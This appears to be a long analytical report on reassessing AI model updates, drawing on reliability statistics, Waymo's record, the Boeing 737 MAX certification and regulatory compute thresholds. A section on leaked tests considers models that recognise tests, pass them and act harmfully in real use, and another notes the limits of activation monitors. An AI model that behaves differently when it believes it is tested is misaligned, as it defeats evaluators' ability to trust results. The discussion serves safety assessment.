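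The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but it now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One of its methods, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into sentences by training two language models together. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the information, although a human reader could still misunderstand it.

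Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An approver can reasonably treat a warning from one as a reason to investigate. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence and does not justify a developer skipping the behavioural tests.

### A record of forecasts

In experiments so far, side effects have sometimes spread widely and sometimes not. An approver cannot infer from these experiments how often a particular developer's updates stay within their intended area. To find out, the developer would have to predict the side effects of each update, measure them, and keep the results.

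Suppose a developer keeps a fixed list of 200 behaviours, such as refusing requests for malware or reporting failed tasks honestly. Before training each update, it states which behaviours it means to change and which it expects to change as a side effect. Someone outside the team then measures all 200 in the old and new versions. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten would show a change even if nothing had changed, so the measurer needs a stricter threshold or a second round of tests. The measurer should also compare the two versions on a random sample of real prompts, to catch changes in behaviour not on the list.

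After 50 updates, the record might show 400 real changes, of which the developer intended 150, predicted another 170 and missed 80. To judge whether the predictions took any skill, an approver could compare them with a simple rule, such as always predicting changes in the behaviours that changed most often before. This comparison is needed because, in the study of activation steering, knowing which behaviours are sensitive was a better guide to the largest effects than the forecasting method.

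If nearly all the changes were intended, the developer would have a good argument for retesting only part of the model's behaviour. If many were unintended but predicted, it could extend the tests to the areas where it had predicted them. If most were surprises, Adelard would be right about that developer's models, and every update would need the full set of tests.

The record would have to separate different kinds of change, because 40 successful forecasts about light fine-tuning are weak evidence that forecasts about replacing the base model will succeed. It would also have to include versions that the developer abandoned, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. A record of only released updates would omit the worst side effects, because those had stopped the release.

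## What testing and past operation can show about rare failures

A developer can check such forecasts only for behaviour that occurs often enough to measure. A fault that harms one user in a million would probably not appear in tests of 200 behaviours, but it may matter more than all the faults that appear. If nothing outside the model limits the harm, the approver needs evidence that the fault is rare.

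### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is almost equal to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives:

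*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 uses can be 95% confident that the system fails in no more than about 3 uses in 1,000. The same equation gives the figure of 59 runs for a reactor simulation.

The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

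Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If it were 20% safer, testers would need to drive it roughly 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving that it was safer at all. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test-driving alone cannot establish it before the cars go on sale.

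### Tests that would last a million years

Aircraft engineers met this problem earlier, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, or about 10 billion hours between failures on average. A single copy under test would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

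Developers can also test a program, fix each bug they find, and extend the trend in its failure rate to predict how reliable it will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. By that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the failure rate required in flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

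Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Language models have a similar advantage because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But testers also have to check whether each answer is right, and they point out that this often takes longer than producing it. Checking 3 million answers would be enough to support a claim of one failure in a million, but at six minutes per answer, it would take a person about 150 years of full-time work.

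Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must have had good reason to expect a million before testing began.

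Fixing faults makes it harder to support a claim that failures are rare, because a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the damage a bad fix could do, and no way to become confident in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Thousands of customers using the software might find such a fault, even though a test almost never would.

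Western aviation regulators require software developers to follow demanding practices, such as those in DO-178C, instead of asking for statistical proof that the software has no catastrophic design faults. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of one in 10,000, and running that many tests is often practical.

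Neither answer is easy to apply to an open-ended AI system. Aviation's methods for checking conventional software work much less well on learned models, and a chatbot has no separate safety system that can catch all its mistakes.

### Starting from what an assessor can defend

Unlike a new product, an updated system has the record of the version it replaces. Assessors often count that record in full, which can hide a dangerous change, or ignore it, which makes the developer gather evidence from scratch even after a minor change.

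In Bayesian inference, an assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it using test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and a prior guessed for convenience may determine the conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the test results.

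For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a driverless car's death rate is at most a hundredth of that of human drivers, and have no firm view beyond that. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car with that rate misses the target but is more likely than any worse car to have a clean record.

After 69 million miles, the safer car would have a 99% chance of having caused no deaths, and the more dangerous one a 47% chance. If there have been none, the probability that the car meets the target is:

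0.9 × 0.99 ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, quote a figure of 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the rule of three requires. But the lower figure applies only to someone who was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than the target.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

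That initial confidence could come partly from an older version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its emergency shutdown system. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails in no more than one demand in 1,000, and has some confidence that the new system is no worse.

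The table gives the highest average failure rate that the assessor would have to accept for the new system. The values for the untested cases follow from the paper's formula.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

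Before the new system is tested, doubt about whether it is an improvement cancels nearly all the credit it gets from the old system's record. If there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and a separate 1% chance that the old one was not as good as it seemed, then in the worst case there is an 11% chance that the new system always fails. A few tests without failures make that very unlikely, and after 1,000 the assessor's original confidence hardly matters.

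But no number of clean tests brings the result below 0.1%, because a new system that is "no worse than the old system" may be just as bad, and the assessor never claimed that the old system failed less than once in 1,000 demands.

A fuller description of the old system can lower this floor, but doubt about whether the new system is an improvement then sets another. In another example, the assessor can assign probabilities to all the old system's possible failure rates, which average about one in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse gets a worst-case average failure rate of 2.6 in 100,000. An assessor who is 90% confident gets 11.4 in 100,000, and more tests could never bring that below 8.6.

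The ordinary formula, which ignores the old system, requires 40,394 tests without a failure to put a 99% confidence limit at 11.4 failures in 100,000. The assessor with 10% doubt needs more than twice as many tests to reach the same figure, although in that case the figure is a worst-case average, not a confidence limit. Still, an old record may save little or no testing if the assessor seriously doubts that the replacement is as good as the old system.

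Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one underestimates the risk, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, this prior gives an average of about 0.9 failures in 100,000, about a third of the conservative value of 2.6.

The old system might have been very bad. The simple method almost rules that out, because a new system that was equally bad would have failed the tests. But the new system could be an improved version of a very bad one, just good enough to pass the tests and still worse than the assessor would like.

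The floor no longer applies if the assessor believes the old system may have no faults. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor gives this a 50% chance, and 10,000 tests without a failure then bring the worst average below 4 in 100,000, even with 10% doubt about the improvement. Such a belief might be reasonable for a small shutdown program that engineers have analysed thoroughly, but not for a tumour classifier known to make mistakes.

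### Putting a number on "no worse"

Confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one has a large effect, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on it. It can reasonably be high if engineers add a separate monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, but should be lower if they retrain a model and cannot predict where its behaviour will change.

The developer's record with earlier updates can help estimate the chance that the next one will succeed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If all ten earlier updates succeeded, that chance is 11 in 12, or about 92%. This assumes that the next update is like the earlier ones.

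Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence from an old context should count in a new one. In one example, a car that has driven in winter will now drive in summer, when dangerous conditions make up 9% of the situations it meets instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that the car will fail no more often in summer than in winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones.

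More winter evidence brings diminishing returns. With 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, the assessor is about 84% confident that the car meets its safety target. A thousand clean winter situations raise that confidence to about 90%, and then it levels off. The car's software stays the same throughout. The paper treats retraining as a similar change of context but leaves calculations for software updates to later work, and 90% confidence is probably harder to justify in a retrained model than in better weather.

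### How far ahead the evidence reaches

An approver can ask whether a fleet is likely to be safe until the next review, instead of whether it will be safe for its whole life. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation over which the risk stays acceptable. Each period of safe operation extends the horizon, which justifies more operation.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that cars have driven 19 million miles without an accident can be 95% confident that the next million miles will also be accident-free. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month would cover that million in ten months, but a fleet ten times as large would cover it in one. As a fleet grows, the same confidence therefore applies to a shorter period, even when every car performs well. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference for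 the same calculation, which lets an assessor also take account of what they knew before operation began.

Updates limit how much operating evidence each version can accumulate. If a developer replaces the model every month, each version has only a month's record of its own, and any claim about a longer period depends on counting evidence from earlier versions.

Early operation is especially good at revealing that an assessment was badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, say risk estimates should allow for such errors, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment can be. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models crash in no more than one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% crash in one flight in 100. A passenger on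 a new model would then face a crash risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%.

After 1,000 flights without a crash, the aircraft is almost certainly not a bad model, and the estimated risk falls to about one in 7 million. But if the bad models crashed only once in 100,000 flights, 1,000 safe flights would hardly change the estimate. A short trial of a new AI model similarly protects well against gross faults but very little against subtle ones.

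### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has one of the largest operating records of any learned system that can kill people. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Based on the company's figures, they had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, compared with 1,024 expected of average human drivers in the same areas. About three crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected.

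The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show how the death rate compares with that of human drivers. The rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

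The record also combines miles from many versions of the software and hardware, because Waymo's statistics would be weaker if the miles were divided by version. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and counted 220.6 million by March 2026. About half the miles are therefore less than a year old, and about 51 million come from April to June 2026. The record would include no miles driven by a version introduced in July.

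At the pace of those three months, Waymo's fleet drives about 557,000 miles a day. The table lists how long one version would need to run without a crash of each kind to show, by the rule of three, that it was no worse than human drivers. The rate for deaths is national, while the others come from the areas where Waymo operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Days for Waymo's fleet |
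|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | About 1.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 26 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 490 |

A good version would still have some minor crashes, so it would need rather longer than the time in the first row. Even so, Waymo could learn within weeks whether a new version causes more injuries than human drivers, but it would have to leave the software unchanged for well over a year to learn the same about deaths.

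Comparing a new version with the approved one is much harder than comparing it with human drivers, because the safer the baseline, the more miles the comparison takes. Waymo has recorded three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 271 million miles without one, which would take about 16 months, to show that it was no worse.

The combined record is therefore weaker evidence about the current software than about Waymo's development process, which has apparently produced a series of safe versions. Waymo uses the record in roughly this way, requiring each new release to meet acceptance criteria before it goes on the road and treating the mileage as a later check on whether that process works.

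The analysis also leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. The 271 million miles therefore did not cover the conditions faced by the cars that entered a freeway construction closure in November.

### When the inputs change

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If a car fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000 and one ordinary situation in 100,000, its overall failure rate is about 10 in 100,000 in summer and 15 in 100,000 in winter. A summer record would therefore understate the winter failure rate by a third, even if the software stayed the same.

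An assessor can reduce this problem by estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for driving systems. If the mix of situations changes, the assessor can recalculate the overall rate. This works for conditions such as rain and darkness, but a list of situations cannot include a kind of request that users have not yet thought of.

Language models raise this difficulty even when the overall mix of uses stays the same, because people use them differently. Zhao treats reliability as specific to each user. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in one answer in 10,000 overall, but all the errors are in answers about drug interactions, which make up 1% of its answers. A pharmacist who asks only about drug interactions would get one harmful answer in every 100.

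Anthropic's two searches for break-ins by its models show how widely rates can differ. The first found about one serious incident per 47,000 records. The second, much larger search found no others as serious, which by the rule of three implies a rate below one in 160 million. Chance cannot explain such a difference, so either the models were doing different things in the two sets of records or the larger search was much worse at finding incidents. An approver would have to know which before applying either rate to a new version.

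### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

Test questions often end up in training data, because people publish them or the developer uses failed tests to improve the model. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its safety tests, which appears to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 cases. If 2,000 of the tests were in its training data, only the other 1,000 show how it handles new cases, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to three in 1,000. A developer that does not know which tests have leaked cannot make this correction.

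The possibility that a model recognises tests puts a floor under an assessor's risk estimate, much like the one in Littlewood and colleagues' calculations. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model detects every test, behaves perfectly in all of them, and does something harmful in one real task in 1,000. However many tests the model passes, the assessor must allow for an average risk of at least 5% × 0.1%, or one harmful act in 20,000 tasks. Passed tests slightly raise the probability of this kind of model, because they rule out models that misbehave openly.

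The developer therefore needs evidence about whether the model recognises tests, which is hard to get because the available measures are imperfect. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, but this check is getting weaker too.

Records of real use can supply the missing evidence if the model cannot detect which tasks people will examine. In 60,000 randomly chosen real tasks, a model with the harmful habit described above would produce about 60 harmful acts. If reviewers examined all of these tasks and found no harmful acts, that would practically rule out the habit, provided that they would recognise the harm. The same review would be unlikely to catch a model that acts harmfully only when one rare opportunity arises.

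### What would settle the question

Better records would show how far evidence can replace a limit on harm. A developer would need to log the version in use, the amount of use and the kind of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that leaving out the kind of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. In its example, a car's safety monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers, but a log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish them.

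Such records could test whether developers are right when they believe an update is no worse. By the rule of three, if about 30 updates in a row turned out to be no worse, an approver could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of that developer's updates makes things worse. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take about 300 updates in a row. As with the record of forecasts, the count would have to cover similar updates and include the bad ones.

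For deaths and other very rare harms, even this would not work directly, because developers replace most versions long before anyone could measure the rate of such harms. Researchers would have to find a more common event that predicts the rare one, such as near misses for fatal crashes. Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such indicators and actual accidents as a major concern. To test it, researchers could check across many versions whether those with more near misses also had more injuries, and then whether fleets with more injuries had more deaths. If the link held across updates, a few weeks of near-miss data could provide evidence about a death rate that is too low to measure while any single version is in use. Near misses would not predict the deaths a new version might cause if the link changed whenever developers retrained the model.

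## Who decides that a change is small

The developer usually decides whether a change is small enough to skip review, as it does under the American rules for nuclear plants and medical devices and the UN regulation for cars. Nobody gathers evidence about a change that skips review, so if the developer classes a large change as small, even strict standards at the later stages will not catch it.

### A small function that grew

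The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2011 Boeing was considering a new aircraft to replace it, but American Airlines was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing design instead. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an industry analyst's estimate that this would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of the original. The FAA approved it in March 2017 with an amended type certificate, which builds on the earlier aircraft's approval and focuses the review on the differences.

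The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only if sensors showed both a high g-force and a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar tendency at low speed, Boeing let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and it could act repeatedly.

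A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS could now move the stabiliser further, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

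A Boeing engineer raised concerns in December 2015 about MCAS relying on a single sensor, and staff discussed repeated activation in June 2016. The House Committee found that Boeing dismissed such concerns or dealt with them inadequately. Boeing also assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. False sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

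Boeing had strong reasons to treat MCAS as a minor addition. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, and a new flight-control function might have led the FAA to require that training. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee accuses Boeing of playing down the fact that MCAS was a "new system" to avoid closer scrutiny and more training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the final report's five main factors, which include production pressure and the "conflicted representation" of Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf.

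Democratic staff wrote the report, and the FAA's head at the time, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken. But both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, the rules allowed a function to become about four times as powerful without a new review of the whole function. Outside approval was not enough to prevent this. The FAA approved the aircraft, but many of its staff were working from an outdated description of MCAS.

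### The changed product rule

The US rule on modified aircraft, 14 CFR 21.101, is known as the changed product rule. By default, a modified aircraft must meet the safety requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, however old the original design is. The manufacturer may keep to earlier requirements in three situations:

- The change is not "significant".
- The part of the aircraft in question is not affected by the change.
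- Meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with earlier relevant design changes, which gives some protection against a large change being made in many small steps. A separate rule requires a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

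The exceptions still left much of the old design under old requirements. Boeing argued successfully that it would be impractical for the MAX to meet parts of a newer rule on how the cockpit alerts pilots to faults. The joint review recommended that authorities instead evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to re-examine the process for amended certificates and to work with foreign authorities towards whole-aircraft evaluation. Manufacturers must now disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command and report later changes to those systems. The act also restricts the FAA's power to delegate checks on critical design features to the manufacturer before reviewing the underlying assumptions.

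Another section barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were nearly finished but not ready by then. Congress found it hard to hold them to a rule it had only just passed, and exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

### A change that nobody filed

At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that staff would normally move about a third of the reactor's fuel into the storage pool during refuelling. For years they routinely moved all of it, sometimes sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed, which put more heat into the pool than the analysis covered. An engineer, George Galatis, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the practice in 1995. The agency's inspector general found that agency staff had known about it.

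All three reactors were out of service by spring 1996, and the owner never restarted Unit 1. In 1997 the NRC fined the company a record $2.1 million. The agency also found discrepancies at other plants and began to read its rule on plant changes literally, so that even a tiny increase in risk needed permission. The 1999 revision, which allows minimal increases, was partly a reaction to that strictness.

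Boeing had at least recorded its enlargement of MCAS as a design change. At Millstone, the departure from the analysis had become routine, and people do not screen routine practices as changes. The use of an AI product can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A hospital might approve an assistant for drafting letters, and two years later its doctors might be using it to choose doses.

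### What sends a changed model back

The leading AI developers have written their own rules for reassessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these rules specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, and how and when the developer will test for them.

The earliest versions relied on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and DeepMind also set time limits for accumulated fine-tuning. All three companies later moved towards judgements about the model:

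- Anthropic's policy, as rewritten in February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model in between.
- OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights, that make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable.
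- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires another assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Words such as "significantly", "unexpectedly" and "materially" let the company use what it knows when deciding whether a change is small. They also let a company under pressure call a change small because that is convenient, without breaking its own rule.

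California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. It does not define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to state in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore writes and applies the criterion, which outsiders can read and criticise. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

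Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue and the one-third test does not apply.

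A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is very high for fine-tuning. Betley's team produced emergent misalignment with only 6,000 examples. If each contained 500 tokens (word fragments), that would be 3 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier using about the same compute per token would need roughly 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than 1.6 million times as many as in those examples.

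### Why computation is a weak guide

Regulators like to measure training computation because a developer knows the amount before training ends and an auditor can check it against hardware records. But two models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly in what they can do.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison for OpenAI's models that uses Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

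| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

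Counting all the computation, including reinforcement learning, would fix only part of the problem. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even counting the later stages of training, and some of them advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more. Better algorithms account for much of the gain in ability. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year for the same ability, a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year would take 10<sup>26</sup> the next year and about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. A fixed threshold would stop covering models of that ability even if the law stayed the same.

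Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on 10<sup>26</sup> left the Hugging Face hack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A lower threshold would cover more models for a few years, until algorithms improved again.

Limits on one input may also push developers towards others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that limits on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

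### Capability and use as alternatives

Testing a model's capabilities comes closer to what an approver cares about, but it gives a result only after training and depends on good tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If the weaker of two models already solves nearly every task, the scores cannot show how much stronger the other is.

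People can also read the same evidence differently. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR investigated the company, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's redactions make her conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

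A government can set the capability test itself. A presidential order of June 2026 told American agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model for the test. But developers submit their models voluntarily, so they still decide whether a model is tested at all.

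Reassessment can also depend on whether the system has a new purpose, new users or new permissions. This is the easiest condition for an outsider to check, since they can see, for example, whether a bank's assistant has gained the ability to send payments. The table compares the three approaches for some hypothetical changes.

| Change | More than a third of the original computation? | Higher capability score? | New use? |
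|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs | No | Probably not | No |
| Reinforcement learning that greatly improves reasoning | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Letting a bank's assistant send payments | No | No | Yes |
| Training a base model with ten times the computation | Yes | Probably | Not necessarily |

Each of the last three changes meets at least one of the three conditions in the table, so an approver who used all three would catch more changes than one who used only the best condition. Kaplan also favours a combination, including capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company. The first change could still meet none of the three conditions, although it may make a model malicious. A rule for reassessment therefore also needs a condition about conduct, such as a worse result on a fixed set of alignment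 tests, which is a condition GPT-6.1 Astra would have met.

### The case for letting developers screen their own changes

Developers know far more about a change than anyone else. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes repeating fixed tests across model generations to find regressions and tracking signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning. An outside reviewer who saw only the finished model would miss that history. Developers can also act immediately, which matters when the change fixes a security hole.

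The most practical objection to outside screening is the number of changes. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a year to its prompts, tools, filters and models. If an outsider needed 40 hours to decide whether each one was small, the screening alone would take 80,000 hours a year, the work of about 45 full-time staff. Most of that time would go on changes that needed no review, and the reviewers might well get into the habit of saying yes.

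### The case for an outside decision

The argument for having outsiders decide rests on incentives. A developer that calls a change large faces delay and expense, while the harm from wrongly calling it small may fall on other people, years later. Boeing's staff knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but this did not prevent the fatal 737 MAX crashes.

Even developers who ask for regulation have interests in its details. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. This is a reason not to rely on a company's reputation for caution, though it does not show that Anthropic misjudges its own models. The Decoder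 reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The article adds that compulsory reviews would favour large, rich companies, including OpenAI.

An outside rule also has to work when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a way to classify the work of AI companies so that a law could limit the part that makes models more capable. The definition is meant to withstand such relabelling, and to include some harmless work rather than miss work that matters. The same preference makes sense for changes to a model, as long as an unnecessary review takes days rather than months.

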